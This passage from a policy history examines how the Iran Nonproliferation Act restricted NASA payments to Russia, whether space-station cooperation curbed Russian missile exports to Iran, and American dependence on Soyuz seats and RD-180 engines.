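These are press reports, and some describe contracts that the parties may never have carried out. In one of the more concrete reports, a front company sold Iran 22 tons of steel suitable for missiles in 1998, but the shipment got no further than Azerbaijan. American intelligence supported the reports of Russian help. Early in 1998 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told a Senate committee that this help had put Iran further ahead than earlier estimates had suggested. The Rumsfeld Commission on missile threats concluded that year that the help had "greatly accelerated" Iran's programme.

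Moscow denied American allegations in January 1999, but in July 1998 it had begun investigating seven Russian organisations over suspected illegal exports to Iran, and had closed the course for Iranian students at the Baltic university. Russia is unlikely to have done this without grounds for suspicion. The evidence that Russian organisations were helping Iran is fairly strong. It is weaker on how valuable the help was and who in the Russian government had approved it. The claim about the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, would implicate the state directly, but it rests on a single press report.

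Iran first tested the medium-range Shahab-3 missile in the summer of 1998. The CIA later judged that technology and materials from Russia had helped speed up its development, though it is hard to say by how much. Development then went more slowly than analysts had expected. Squassoni and Smith found that seven years after the test Iran had still not fielded the missile in any quantity, although Iran said it was operational and in production. Russian help may have helped Iran fly the missile sooner without giving it everything it needed to produce the missile in large numbers.

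Separately, Russia openly agreed in 1995 to finish Iran's civilian nuclear power station at Bushehr for $800 million or more. The United States objected until 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008). Russia had insisted on international safeguards, and it began delivering fuel in December 2007 on condition that Iran return the spent fuel, from which a state could extract plutonium.

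American debate often failed to distinguish Russian help with Iran's nuclear programme from help with its missiles. *Reevaluating the Process* (Rosenow and Whiting, 2005), a Harvard master's study written for a NASA station manager, describes the act mainly as an attempt to stop the nuclear help. But James Sensenbrenner, the chairman of the House Science Committee, said the payment ban was in the bill because of published reports that organisations under the Russian Space Agency were violating the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

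### From a veto to a unanimous vote

Congress first tried compulsory sanctions. The Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act, which passed both houses by overwhelming margins in 1998, would have obliged the United States to sanction those who supplied Iran with missile technology. Clinton vetoed it on 23 June, objecting that it required too little evidence and left the president no choice about imposing sanctions.

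To head off a vote to override his veto, Clinton used an executive order to sanction the seven organisations that Moscow was investigating. The order gave him wider powers to ban American aid to foreign organisations that helped weapons programmes, as well as trade with them and purchases from them. In January 1999 his administration sanctioned three more Russian institutions, but reports of Russian help continued.

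Benjamin Gilman, who chaired the House International Relations Committee, introduced the Iran Nonproliferation Act in May 1999. It covered nuclear, chemical, biological and advanced conventional weapons as well as missiles. Every six months, the president would have to report to Congress on anyone abroad who, according to "credible information", had supplied Iran with listed technology. He could then impose sanctions or explain in writing why he had not. This met Clinton's objection to compulsory sanctions but made it more awkward for him to do nothing.

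Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and Clinton signed it on 14 March 2000. According to Rosenow and Whiting, though, many members had serious reservations about the bill's effect on the space station but found it difficult to vote against stopping the spread of weapons. Some supporters also hoped that the ban would make the station less dependent on Russia and "turn off the faucet" of NASA money.

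### How the payment ban worked

Section 6 of the act banned "extraordinary payments". *The International Space Station and the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA)* (Smith and Squassoni, 2005) quotes the original definition, which covered payments in cash or in kind for station work that Russia had promised to do at its own expense. It also covered payments for any station work, or goods and services for human spaceflight, not already required by a contract in force on 1 January 1999. NASA could therefore finish paying for what it had ordered but could not order anything new.

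The ban applied to the space agency, to every organisation under its control and to the rest of the Russian government. To lift it, the president had to make three findings:

1. It was Russian policy to oppose the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and missiles to carry them, to Iran.
2. The Russian government, including its police, intelligence and export control agencies, was showing a "sustained commitment" to finding and preventing such transfers.
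3. Neither the space agency nor any organisation under it had made a reportable transfer to Iran in the previous year.

The president had to give Congress five days' notice and a written justification. The findings had to come in the same fiscal year as the payments, so a president who wanted to keep paying would have had to repeat the findings every year.

Any government could meet the first test by announcing a suitable policy. The second required the president to judge Russia's effort, and a friendly president might have judged it generously. The third was the hardest to satisfy, because one sale by one institute could block payments to the whole Russian space industry. However, the act, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, let the president disregard a transfer if it had not materially helped a weapons programme, or if Russia had imposed "meaningful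 penalties" on the culprit. Moscow could therefore have restored the agency's clean record by punishing offenders.

The act also allowed some payments without the three findings. NASA could pay Russia if the president told Congress the payment was necessary to prevent "imminent loss of life" or grievous injury on the station. Within 30 days he had to report how far Russia had met the normal conditions and how NASA would avoid needing another such payment. Other exceptions covered work on Russia's Service Module and up to $14 million for docking hardware that NASA already planned to buy.

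Clinton used the docking exception in June 2000. NASA also wanted to interpret "imminent" broadly so it could make other purchases that year, but dropped the idea after strong criticism at a House hearing in October. The Congressional Research Service reported a widespread belief that Clinton and Bush did not make the three findings because they could not have certified that Russian organisations had stopped supplying Iran.

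### How NASA came to need an exemption

When the act passed, withholding new payments seemed likely to do NASA little harm. NASA had the space shuttle and was developing a rescue craft to bring four people home in an emergency. It had not yet spent all the money in its original contract with Russia. Under a 1996 barter agreement, Russia also owed NASA the use of 11 Soyuz capsules, which carried crews and stayed docked at the station as lifeboats.

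Over the next four years NASA lost most of its alternatives. The Bush administration cancelled the rescue craft in 2001 because the station's costs were rising, and later cancelled another vehicle, the Orbital Space Plane. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven, and NASA grounded the remaining shuttles until July 2005. In the meantime, Russia carried the station's crews under the 1996 agreement without charging NASA. In January 2004 Bush announced that the shuttle would retire in 2010, although its replacement was not due until 2014.

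The free seats made it easy to put off a decision. When a congressional committee asked after the Columbia accident whether NASA needed relief from the act, NASA administrator Sean O'Keefe said no. Rosenow and Whiting report that this surprised NASA's station staff in Houston. The staff's legal team estimated that it spent "almost all" of its time preparing requests for approval to buy from Russia under the old contracts. One employee called the paperwork a "living hell". Staff in Houston wanted the restrictions eased, as did the manager who commissioned the study, so these descriptions may be somewhat exaggerated. Officials at headquarters saw some benefits in the restrictions, including closer scrutiny of spending and more pressure on Russia to deliver what it had already promised.

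The last of the 11 Soyuz capsules launched in October 2005 and was due back in April 2006. After that, Russia could sell the seats to anyone, and its officials had repeatedly said they would not carry Americans for free. Without a Soyuz as a lifeboat, Americans could stay on the station only while a shuttle was docked there. Once the shuttle retired, they would have no way to reach it.

In May 2005 the House declared that Congress should not weaken the act "to serve lesser policy priorities", which some took to mean the space station. Two months later the Bush administration asked Congress to let NASA buy from Russia. Squassoni and Smith describe alternatives, such as buying the designs and know-how to build Soyuz capsules in the United States, or treating their maker, Energia, as outside the ban. NASA could also have paid astronauts from Europe, Canada or Japan to do its research. Most of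 these ideas faced obstacles of cost, time, safety or politics.

Congress chose a temporary exemption, without claiming that Russia had met the original terms, and Bush signed it on 22 November 2005. The Senate-passed version of the U.S. Congress' *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* (2005) began by quoting an intelligence report that Russian organisations were still making prohibited kinds of sales. The final law required the president to name every Russian recipient of station money and assess whether each payment harmed American efforts to stop the spread of missiles.

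| Date | Change to the act |
|---|---|
| November 2005 | Exempted station payments until 1 January 2012; added Syria |
| October 2006 | Added North Korea |
| September 2008 | Extended the exemption to 1 July 2016 |
| January 2013, December 2019, December 2024 | Further amendments; the exemption now runs to 31 December 2030 |

The Congressional Research Service cites a report that the House added Syria to make up for weakening the terms on Russia. The president would have to certify Russian conduct toward three countries instead of one, but NASA would no longer need the certification to pay for its flights.

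NASA soon needed the exemption extended, because a Soyuz took 36 months to build and NASA had to order in 2008 the capsules it would use in 2012. Russia sent its forces into Georgia in August 2008, which made members of Congress less willing to grant the extension. They still passed it the following month, as part of a large spending bill. According to NASA's account in *Despite Waiver, NASA To Stop Using Russian Cargo Vehicle*, the agency could not have concluded its next deal for Soyuz capsules without the extension.

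The ban remains in American law under what is now the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act. But the current definition of extraordinary payments, as CustomsMobile gives it, excludes payments for work the United States needs to meet its obligations under the station agreements, as long as the work is done and paid for before 31 December 2030. The definition also no longer mentions human spaceflight in general.

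In July 2026 NASA and Roscosmos, Russia's current space agency, agreed to keep operating the station and exchanging seats through 2030, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). Because the act covers payments in kind, these exchanges probably depend on the exemption too. GAO reports that NASA plans to bring the station down in 2030. If both dates hold, the ban will not apply in full again until the station is gone.

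### Punishing the space agency for other people's sales

The act put pressure on the space agency because it received NASA's money, but the agency could not necessarily stop the sales. Rosenow and Whiting describe it as a small organisation that mainly managed agreements among companies, which owned their own factories and equipment. It had even less influence over the FSB or the ministries of defence and atomic energy, whose dealings with Iran also worried Washington. Yet the president's second finding covered the conduct of the whole government, so the agency could lose NASA's business even if every organisation under it complied.

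The definition of control was also broad, covering any organisation that had ever belonged to the agency and any company in which the agency had ever held a controlling interest. This stopped Russia from restoring a clean record simply by moving an offending institute to another ministry, but it also made the agency answerable for organisations that no longer had to obey it.

The payments were small compared with some of Russia's interests in Iran. The Bushehr contract alone was worth at least as much as everything NASA had paid Russia from 1994 to 1998, and the atomic energy ministry, which ran the project, had no station money to lose. The act also did not restrict American payments to Russia through the defence and energy departments. John Holdren, a Harvard science policy specialist, told Rosenow and Whiting that the issues at stake were "much larger than the space station". His colleague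 Graham Allison thought the act had had little effect except on the station.

Representative Dana Rohrabacher, who had helped draft Section 6, told a hearing in June 2005 that the strategy "has not worked". He blamed both administrations for threatening Russia without offering it anything in return. The act did allow NASA to resume buying if Russia complied, but it offered nothing for partial progress. By 2003 Russia had updated seven export control lists, extended its rules to intangible transfers of technology, created an export control commission and given a department the power to enforce the rules. None of this was enough to allow a payment. Releasing some money for each verified improvement would have given Russia's space agency more to show the rest of its government, but the United States would also have been paying while some sales continued.

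The larger flaw was that enforcing the condition could harm the United States more than Russia. NASA could stop buying from Russia as long as it had another way to reach the station and bring its crews home. Without one, refusing to pay would have kept Americans off a station on which the United States had spent more than $40 billion, while Russia could have sold the seats to others. Congress had planned for that situation only by including an exception for emergencies. If it had funded a rescue craft and a replacement for the shuttle before imposing the condition, it could have enforced the condition for longer.

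### The case for keeping the condition

Defenders of Section 6 argued that it gave the space agency a financial reason to press for restraint inside the Russian government. The State Department said that Koptev had introduced significant security controls at many of the agency's organisations. A NASA official said the act put pressure on Russia to improve its record. Neither statement shows that the act caused the change. American launch quotas had put similar pressure on the agency in 1998 and 1999, and the State Department credited wider cooperation between the two countries for some of Russia's export control reforms.

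The ban also kept NASA from paying for Russian cargo flights beyond those Russia already owed. NASA could not buy a commercial launch to the station on the American Atlas V rocket either, because part of the money would have gone to Russia for the engines. In 1999, the House International Relations Committee had foreseen that the ban would affect future contracts, and considered this justified by the danger of Russian weapons technology reaching Iran. But the ban may have cost Russia less than these examples suggest, because the Bush administration might not have approved the purchases anyway. Some people at NASA believed it had an informal policy of giving Russia no money between the Columbia accident and the 2004 election.

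Russian sales to Iran continued throughout. The State Department reported in August 2005 that Russian organisations were still supplying missile equipment and expertise, despite some progress, and American intelligence reached a similar conclusion about 2006. Sales might have been larger without the act. The slow progress of the Shahab-3 missile is consistent with that, but equally consistent with ordinary engineering trouble or with American analysts having overestimated Iran in 1998. Squassoni and Smith also considered whether the act had pushed Iran toward other suppliers, but Iran's dealings with Pakistan and China had begun before the act passed.

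The exemptions kept one part of the original condition, which bars American agencies from making station payments to any organisation sanctioned under the act, or to an intermediary they expect to pass the money on. This penalty is better aimed than the general ban because it falls on the organisation that made the sale. A supplier of minor parts has good reason to fear it, since NASA could probably buy from someone else. The threat was much less believable against Energia while it built the only spacecraft that could carry Americans to the station, because sanctioning it would have brought back the problem Congress had created the exemption to solve.

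## Judging whether space cooperation restrained missile exports

Russian organisations kept helping Iran's missile programme after Russia joined the space station partnership, but they might have helped more if it had not joined. NASA paid two research centres at George Washington University to assess the partnership's wider political effects, including any effect on missile exports. The centres' directors, Logsdon and Millar, published their assessment in February 2001, eleven months after the Iran Nonproliferation Act became law.

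### One day of expert opinion

NASA's external relations office reviewed a draft but left Logsdon and Millar free to choose the participants and write the conclusions. They invited ten specialists in Russian affairs and American security policy, and did not require them to know about the space programme. Each specialist wrote a short paper, and nine met for a day in December 2000. Logsdon and Millar then compiled a summary from unattributed quotations.

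Anonymity probably made the participants more candid, but readers can't tell how many of them shared a view or who had a stake in it. Rose Gottemoeller, one of the ten, had been on the White House team that designed the space offer in 1993. Leon Fuerth, one of the offer's main architects, addressed the meeting. The assessment records informed opinion. Nobody collected new data, and Logsdon and Millar wrote that direct measurement of the effects "has not yet been seriously attempted".

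Its main finding is that the effect was strong inside the Russian space industry and weaker outside it. Nearly all the participants thought the station had made a significant difference within the industry, which had come under civilian control, opened to the world market and begun to take export rules seriously. Most saw much less effect on Russia as a whole or on its foreign policy. One warned that the space programme would not make Moscow give up its relationship with Iran, because that relationship was too lucrative.

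This pattern is consistent with the threat of losing contracts having restrained companies, because Khrunichev had American contracts to lose and a reactor builder did not. But the pattern would look much the same if the space companies had always been the most likely to turn to the West.

### Export offices and clean records

The participants offered two main pieces of evidence. One was that most of the exporters among the space agency's 104 facilities had set up an export control department or trained someone to make export decisions. The other was the agency's own commission, which helped companies apply for licences and had recently rejected a contract with Taiwan.

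The Taiwan decision is a poor test of restraint toward Iran, since it would also have pleased China. The figure of 104 may not cover everyone the agency was responsible for. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2000 said that the agency, which by then also handled aviation, had about 400 organisations under it.

The export offices had another likely cause. In January 1998 the Russian government began to require approval for any export that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction or missiles, and in May it gave the space agency authority over the commercial space industry. Diamond points out in *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia* that each measure came just before Congress was due to act on its Iran sanctions bill. The timing suggests that Moscow was responding to the threat of sanctions. However, the station and the launch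 contracts may have made that threat more effective by giving Russia trade to lose.

The other piece of evidence was that hardly any of the space station's major Russian contractors had faced sanctions or public accusations of serious export violations. One participant added that the US government believed the aerospace industry had made far fewer improper transfers to Iran than the nuclear power industry. That comparison is not very informative, because building the Bushehr nuclear plant was official Russian policy.

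Russia's partnership in the station also can't explain some changes in the flow of missile technology. Eisenstadt writes in *Russian Arms and Technology Transfers to Iran* that transfers fell significantly between mid-1997 and mid-1998 and then resumed, though Russia was a partner throughout.

### The organisations under sanctions

The United States sanctioned eight Russian organisations for missile help to Iran in July 1998 and January 1999, and two more in January 1999 for nuclear help. The descriptions in the table come mostly from a list of allegations that Wehling and Parrish (1998) compiled from press reports. The one for the Moscow Aviation Institute comes from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Entities for Iranian Dealings*.

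| Organisation | Date of sanctions | Alleged help | Reported space link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic State Technical University | July 1998 | Training in missile design | None |
| Europalace 2000 | July 1998 | Export of special steel | None |
| Glavkosmos | July 1998 | Dual-use technology | State space trading company; no known station role |
| Grafit | July 1998 | Composite material for warheads | None |
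| Inor | July 1998 | Special alloys, foils and manufacturing equipment | None |
| MOSO | July 1998 | Export of special steel | None |
| Polyus | July 1998 | Guidance components | None |
| Moscow Aviation Institute | January 1999 | Flight control | Possible supplier to the RD-180 engine plant |

RFE/RL (1998) reported that Baltic State denied helping Iran. Nine days after Moscow denied the January accusations, The Washington Post quoted First Deputy Prime Minister Yuri Maslyukov as saying that some of the American cases had "turned out to be true".

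None of the eight was a known station contractor. Glavkosmos came closest. The Russian Space Agency had taken over its role as Russia's equivalent of NASA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Missile Technology and Nuclear Reactor Transfers to Iran*, though The New York Times still described Glavkosmos that way. Glavkosmos dealt with companies that worked for American customers. In 1993 and 1994 it renegotiated the Indian engine contract with Energomash and Khrunichev's design bureau, according to the Wisconsin Project. The State Department had also refused to let the Moscow Aviation Institute supply equipment to Energomash's RD-180 plant. "None" in the table means only that accounts of the sanctions mention no link. A maker of alloys or guidance parts could have sold to a station contractor without anyone in Washington noticing.

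The list of sanctioned organisations is also a poor guide to who had helped Iran. Moscow largely determined the July list, since all seven organisations on it came from the nine that Moscow was investigating. Critics complained that the investigation had left out the Russian Space Agency, the state arms exporter, the Central Aerohydrodynamic Institute (TsAGI), the Bauman technical university in Moscow and the engine maker NPO Trud (Parrish and Wehling, *Institutions Suspected by the Russian Government of Violating Export Control Legislation*, 1998). American or Israeli reports had accused all five.

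A station contractor might have escaped sanctions because the United States needed it. Under Clinton's executive order, the secretary of state had to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of sanctions before imposing them. Sanctions on Baltic State did the United States almost no harm, while sanctions on Energia could have stopped work on the station. It is unclear whether any company was spared for this reason, but the possibility makes a lack of sanctions weaker evidence of restraint for a station contractor than for a company the United States could do without.

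Some companies with Western contracts did face accusations. Wehling and Parrish list Energomash and Trud as alleged suppliers of engine parts for the Soviet SS-4 missile. According to the Russian Space Agency, early in 1998 Energomash stopped supplying Iran with special fire-fighting equipment, TsAGI ended its wind tunnel tests for Iran, and the spacecraft builder Lavochkin ended all its Iranian contracts. Lockheed Martin had chosen Energomash's engine two years earlier, so that contract alone had not led Energomash to give up its business with Iran.

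These reports call for some caution. Wehling and Parrish warn that many of the accusations came from unnamed American or Israeli intelligence sources and may have been politically motivated. Supplying fire-fighting equipment is also not the same as supplying missile engines. The space agency, for its part, had an interest in showing that its companies had reformed. The major contractors' record looks better than that of the sanctioned organisations, but it was not spotless.

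### Partners with the most to sell

The United States and Western companies chose their Russian partners selectively. *Russia's Missile Industry and U.S. Nonproliferation Options* (Mizin, 1998) divided the industry into three groups. Mizin was a lawyer at the Russian foreign ministry but wrote in a personal capacity.

| Group | Position in the late 1990s | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Strong government ties and large foreign contracts | Khrunichev, Energia, Energomash |
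| Aspirants | Some state orders, few foreign contracts | Komplex NTT, Makeyev |
| Pariahs | Mostly specialised suppliers far from Moscow, with few orders of any kind | Polyus, Trud |

Mizin thought the leading companies were highly unlikely to sell their know-how to states such as Iran because they were earning millions from the West. The pariah companies, he thought, might be desperate enough to try. But the leading companies had attracted Western partners because they already had products the West wanted. Some American experts estimated that the United States would need ten years and $10 billion to catch up with Russian rocket propulsion. Companies with such products might have found legitimate customers without the station. Comparing Khrunichev with Polyus therefore can't separate the effect of Western contracts from the effect of the advantages that won them.

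Mizin's groups can't serve as an independent test either, because he cites the accusations against Trud and Polyus when he presents them as pariahs. He suggests that a design bureau at Kolomna might also be a pariah, since nobody was buying its short-range missiles, but he mentions no accusation against it.

Iran's needs also influenced who helped it. Iran already had a basic missile design from North Korea and mainly wanted guidance equipment, materials and training. The natural suppliers were materials institutes, instrument makers and universities. A company that assembled large space rockets was less likely to receive such an order, whether or not it worked for NASA.

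Energomash offers better evidence than most companies because, according to Mizin, it was facing closure for lack of Russian orders before it won the RD-180 contract. It also knew how to build liquid-fuelled engines, which Iran wanted. Without the contract, it might have become one of the pariahs. The foreign business plausibly reduced its temptation to sell, but that business came from a commercial rocket maker, not from the space station.

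A company's good behaviour did not guarantee that its employees would behave well. Mizin reports that a department head at a space enterprise, officially paid $350 to $500 a month, could earn another $3,000 to $5,000 through small private firms set up alongside the enterprise. An ordinary engineer usually lived on $150 to $250. Energia laid off 7,000 people between 1991 and 1996. Mizin thought badly paid employees, even at the leading companies, might sell expertise or stolen blueprints, but he believed most missile designers would not seriously consider working for a hostile state.

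### How much of the industry the offer reached

One workshop participant called the station "hardly significant" as a measure against the spread of missiles. The participant argued that the station could involve only a small part of the Russian rocket industry, and that the basic technology was fifty years old and available from many sources.

Mizin estimates that missile manufacturing employed about one million people, including subcontractors. Even if Lockheed's joint venture supported 100,000 people, as its president claimed, that was only a tenth of the total. But a small share could have mattered if it included the people with the rarest skills, and another participant thought the station had attracted some of the best Russian space engineers.

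The argument about old technology is right for simple missiles. According to Wehling and Parrish, most experts considered Iran's Shahab-3 a North Korean missile with few if any changes. The argument is less convincing for longer-range weapons. Mizin lists several skills that were still hard to acquire, such as advanced guidance, heat shielding and making rocket stages work together. Russian specialists could have saved a country years of work on these, though it would still have needed factories and a lot of money.

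Even if the station and launch contracts changed the largest companies' behaviour, others could replace them. Eisenstadt, citing an American official, reports that many of the major companies involved early on were believed to have stopped helping Iran, but that smaller companies and individuals had taken over, mostly providing technical advice. George Tenet, the CIA director, told the Senate in February 2001 that the previous year's transfers had been "substantial". Iran may have lost its best suppliers but kept its access to Russian expertise. The smaller suppliers were harder to find and had less to lose. Eisenstadt notes that many of the sanctioned organisations did no business with the United States, so the sanctions did not affect them.

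### Transfers to China, India and Iraq

One participant called China's Shenzhou spacecraft, which was designed to carry astronauts, "clearly an upgrade of the Soyuz vehicle" and said the case showed "how far things can go without us noticing". The knowledge may therefore have come from Energia, which the partnership was supposed to have won over. But the participant is anonymous and did not say who supplied what.

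If Russia did help China with a capsule for astronauts, it did not necessarily break its 1993 commitment, which concerned missile exports. The station partnership did little to discourage such a sale, because China was not a member and could offer Russian companies separate business. Another participant warned that expelling Russian companies from joint projects might lead them to share even more of their knowledge with China or India.

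Some other reported transfers were closer to what the United States had hoped to prevent. The Wisconsin Project's register of press reports includes Russian help, from the mid-1990s onward, with Sagarika, an Indian submarine-launched ballistic missile. If the reports are accurate, Russia withheld engine technology from India's satellite launcher while helping India build a missile. The register also lists a Russian institute's 1995 sale to Iraq of 810 gyroscopes, which can help guide missiles. Most of them were intercepted in Amman, Jordan.

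### Data that could settle the question

A better study would start with all the missile enterprises that existed in 1992, before NASA and Western companies had chosen most of their partners. It would record what each one made, how many orders it had and which foreign governments had approached it. It would then follow their Western contracts and their improper dealings, including attempted sales and offers they refused. The basic calculation would be:

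effect of partnership = change in improper dealings among partners − change among similar enterprises without Western work

Suppose that the share of partners with improper dealings fell from four in ten before their first Western contract to one in ten afterwards, while the share among similar enterprises that were not partners fell from four in ten to three in ten. The partnership would then account for a fall of two in ten, if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

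It is hard to compare the first partners' dealings with Iran before and after cooperation began. Eisenstadt dates Russian help with Iranian missiles from 1994 or 1995, after Russia had joined the space station, so these companies have almost no earlier record. Companies that won their first large Western contract later, such as Energomash, would be more useful, as would companies that narrowly lost a contract for reasons unrelated to their conduct. The study would also have to count all Russian supplies to Iran's missile program, because a fall in sales by partners would mean little if other Russian sellers replaced them.

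Government files probably contain some of the necessary information. In March 1998, the State Department drew up an unpublished list of 20 Russian organisations that it suspected of passing on missile technology, four months before Moscow named the organisations it was investigating. If several station contractors were on the list, their later escape from sanctions would look more like the result of protection than of good behaviour. If none were, the case for restraint would be stronger, although the companies' advantages before 1993 could still explain part of the difference.

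## Handling dependence on the former rival's rockets

If Washington spared the space companies it needed, the cause was a shift in leverage. In a joint project, leverage depends on what each side would lose if cooperation stopped, and on how soon it could find a substitute:

cost of a break = loss per month × months until a substitute is ready + price of the substitute

The side that would lose less if the partnership ended can credibly threaten to leave it. Comparing the two sides' losses is only a rough guide, because a large government can absorb a loss that would close a factory. The balance of potential losses between the United States and Russia changed a great deal over thirty years.

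| Date | American losses if cooperation stopped | Russian losses if cooperation stopped | Stronger position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Hoped-for savings and support in Congress, but it had the shuttle and its own station design | $400 million, launch customers and probably any successor to Mir | United States |
| 2006 | Its lifeboat, and with it long stays on the station; no new vehicle expected until 2014 | Payments for seats, which it could sell to others | Russia |
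| 2014 | All access for crews, and Atlas V launches once its stock of engines ran out | Income from seats and engines | Russia |
| Late 2026 | Russian propulsion, which American cargo ships can only partly replace | American electricity, and its only station until it builds another | Neither |

### Paying for seats on Soyuz

In January 2006 NASA agreed to pay Russia $43.6 million for a round trip to the station, as *NASA Had No Choice But To Buy Soyuz Flights* (2006) reported. The price covered taking one American up and bringing another home, using the capsule as a lifeboat, and training a third astronaut in Russia. Congress had exempted such payments from the Iran Nonproliferation Act weeks before the agreement.

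| Year | Reported price | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $43.6 million | The round trip, lifeboat and training |
| 2008 | $21.8 million | One seat, at the lowest price |
| 2017 | $74.7 million | Each of five seats bought through Boeing |
| 2018 | $81 million | One seat |
| 2019 | $86 million | One seat |

The figures for 2008 and 2018 come from Business Insider's *Russia is squeezing NASA for more than $3.3 billion*. The 2008 price is exactly half the 2006 one, so the apparent fall is probably a difference in counting. The 2006 payment may have covered what NASA later counted as two seats, in which case the price of a seat nearly quadrupled by 2019. If that payment bought only one seat, the price roughly doubled.

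Americans could reach the International Space Station only on Russian rockets between the last shuttle flight in July 2011 and SpaceX's first crewed flight in May 2020. Russia's costs may explain some of the increase in the price of a seat. But the rouble lost about half its value against the dollar in 2014 and 2015, which should have made a capsule cheaper to build in dollar terms, and the price still rose. Russia's monopoly more likely explains that part of the increase.

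NASA bought 70 seats on flights between 2006 and 2020 for about $3.9 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). Energia had given Boeing the rights to five of these seats to settle a dispute over the bankrupt Sea Launch venture, and Boeing sold them to NASA for $373.5 million.

In 2010, NASA began funding American companies to develop replacement capsules, which it expected to use from 2015. For three years Congress gave the programme less than NASA requested, and NASA moved the date to 2017. Technical problems then caused further delays. NASA's inspector general calculated in 2016 that having the capsules ready in 2015 would have saved the agency nearly $1 billion in payments to Russia for 2017 and 2018.

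By late 2019, NASA could no longer quickly buy more Soyuz seats, because a new Soyuz took three years to build, Russia planned to fly fewer of them, and NASA's legal exemption was about to expire. NASA expected its side of the station to go from three crew members to one in the spring of 2020, which would have left little time for research.

SpaceX's Crew Dragon ended Russia's monopoly that year. The inspector general's office estimated its price at about $55 million a seat, compared with $90 million for Boeing's Starliner, according to *Here's How Much NASA Is Paying Per Seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon*. Even at its most expensive, a Soyuz seat cost slightly less than one on Starliner.

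The savings on seats were small compared with the cost of the new capsules. The last 12 Soyuz seats cost NASA an average of $79.7 million each. At Dragon's price, they would have cost about $300 million less in total, while NASA had awarded about $8.5 billion for the replacement programme by 2019. That money also paid for an American industry and future flights, but much of its value to NASA lay in ending Russia's ability to cut off access to the station.

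### A Russian engine under American military satellites

According to *Beyond the RD-180* (Harrison, Hunter and colleagues, 2017), Lockheed Martin reported that choosing the Russian RD-180 engine for its Atlas rockets saved about $1 billion and five to six years of development. The study received funding from United Launch Alliance, the Boeing and Lockheed Martin joint venture that flew the Atlas V and bought the engines. The purchase also fit the American aim of keeping Russian rocket engineers employed.

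Because it saw the risk of dependence, the Pentagon in 1995 required contractors to move production of any former Soviet engine used for military launches to the United States within four years of the start of full development. The American partner planned a production line, but estimates of its cost reached $500 million to $800 million, and in 2004 the first American-built engine was still not due to fly until 2012. The Air Force abandoned the plan in 2007 and 2008 and relied on a stock of finished engines instead.

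That stock would last roughly two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Space Launch at a Crossroads*. RAND researchers had warned in 2006 that the engine was "a major policy issue" that needed attention soon. But the Atlas V was reliable, and replacing a working engine would have been expensive.

In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea. The United States imposed sanctions on several Russian officials, including Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of defence and space. Rogozin suggested on Twitter that the Americans send their astronauts to the International Space Station "using a trampoline". In May he said that Russia would stop delivering engines, and stop servicing those already delivered, unless the United States guaranteed that it would use them only for civilian launches.

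The same year, an Air Force study group led by Howard Mitchell, a retired general, estimated the damage a cut-off would cause. If the United States could no longer use any RD-180s, it might have to delay 31 launches at a cost of $5 billion, according to *Air Force RD-180 Alternatives Study Finds No Easy Answers*. If it could still use the engines already in the country, it would delay nine launches at a cost of $2.5 billion. Those engines would therefore save about $2.5 billion in a cut-off, provided they did not need Russian servicing.

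Russia would have lost much less money. Each Atlas V uses one RD-180, and the original contract priced the engines at about $9.9 million each. Engines for 31 launches would have brought in about $310 million, or under $1 billion at triple the price. But Energomash had been close to shutting down before the American order, so a ban would have hurt the factory far more than the Russian treasury. Rogozin never carried out his threat, possibly for that reason, and deliveries continued until 2021.

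SpaceX, which wanted the launch business for itself, went to court in Washington to challenge a large Air Force contract with ULA. It argued that payments for engines might benefit Rogozin, because the Russian government owned most of Energomash. On 30 April a judge temporarily banned the payments. She lifted the ban eight days later, after the Treasury, State and Commerce departments told her the purchases did not break the sanctions.

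Congress restricted the engines in its annual defence acts but soon loosened the limits. The act for fiscal 2015 let ULA carry out further military launches with five engines bought before the intervention in Ukraine, and the next year's act raised the number to nine. A spending law passed soon afterwards let ULA compete for launches that year with any engine. The act for fiscal 2017 authorised a total of 18 engines, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

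The Pentagon had argued that a strict limit would be expensive. It estimated that making more use of ULA's other rocket, the Delta IV, would add $1.5 billion to $5 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Says It Needs 18 More RD-180s*. SpaceX's Falcon 9 was cheaper, but the Air Force did not certify it for military satellites until May 2015, and a year later the rocket could reach only four of the eight orbits the military used.

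In 2014, Pentagon advisers estimated that a new engine would take up to six years and $1.5 billion, according to *Replacement of Russia's RD-180 rocket engine may cost US $1.5 bln* (2014). The cost estimate was fairly close to what the government set aside. Congress provided $453 million for the replacement in fiscal 2015 and 2016, and the Pentagon budgeted another $1.2 billion for the following five years, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Bill Caps RD-180 Purchases, Sets Up Potential Battle With HASC*. These sums exclude the companies' own spending.

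The schedule was much too optimistic. Five industry leaders promised Congress engines by 2019, but Katrina McFarland, a senior Pentagon official, warned that there was "no drop-in replacement", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A new engine would need a new rocket, or major changes to the Atlas V, and then certification. At a 2016 U.S. Senate hearing, a senator complained that the Air Force expected to take longer to develop an engine than it had taken to develop the whole Saturn V moon rocket in the 1960s.

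ULA's new Vulcan rocket, which uses American BE-4 engines, first flew in January 2024. The Space Force certified it for military satellites in March 2025, eleven years after Russia annexed Crimea. In the meantime, the Falcon 9, which was already flying in 2014, reduced dependence on Russia more than any engine still in development.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Rogozin, by then head of Roscosmos, again announced that Russia would stop delivering and servicing engines. This time ULA had already received the last engines it needed for the Atlas V, so the announcement had little effect.

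### A station that neither side could easily run alone

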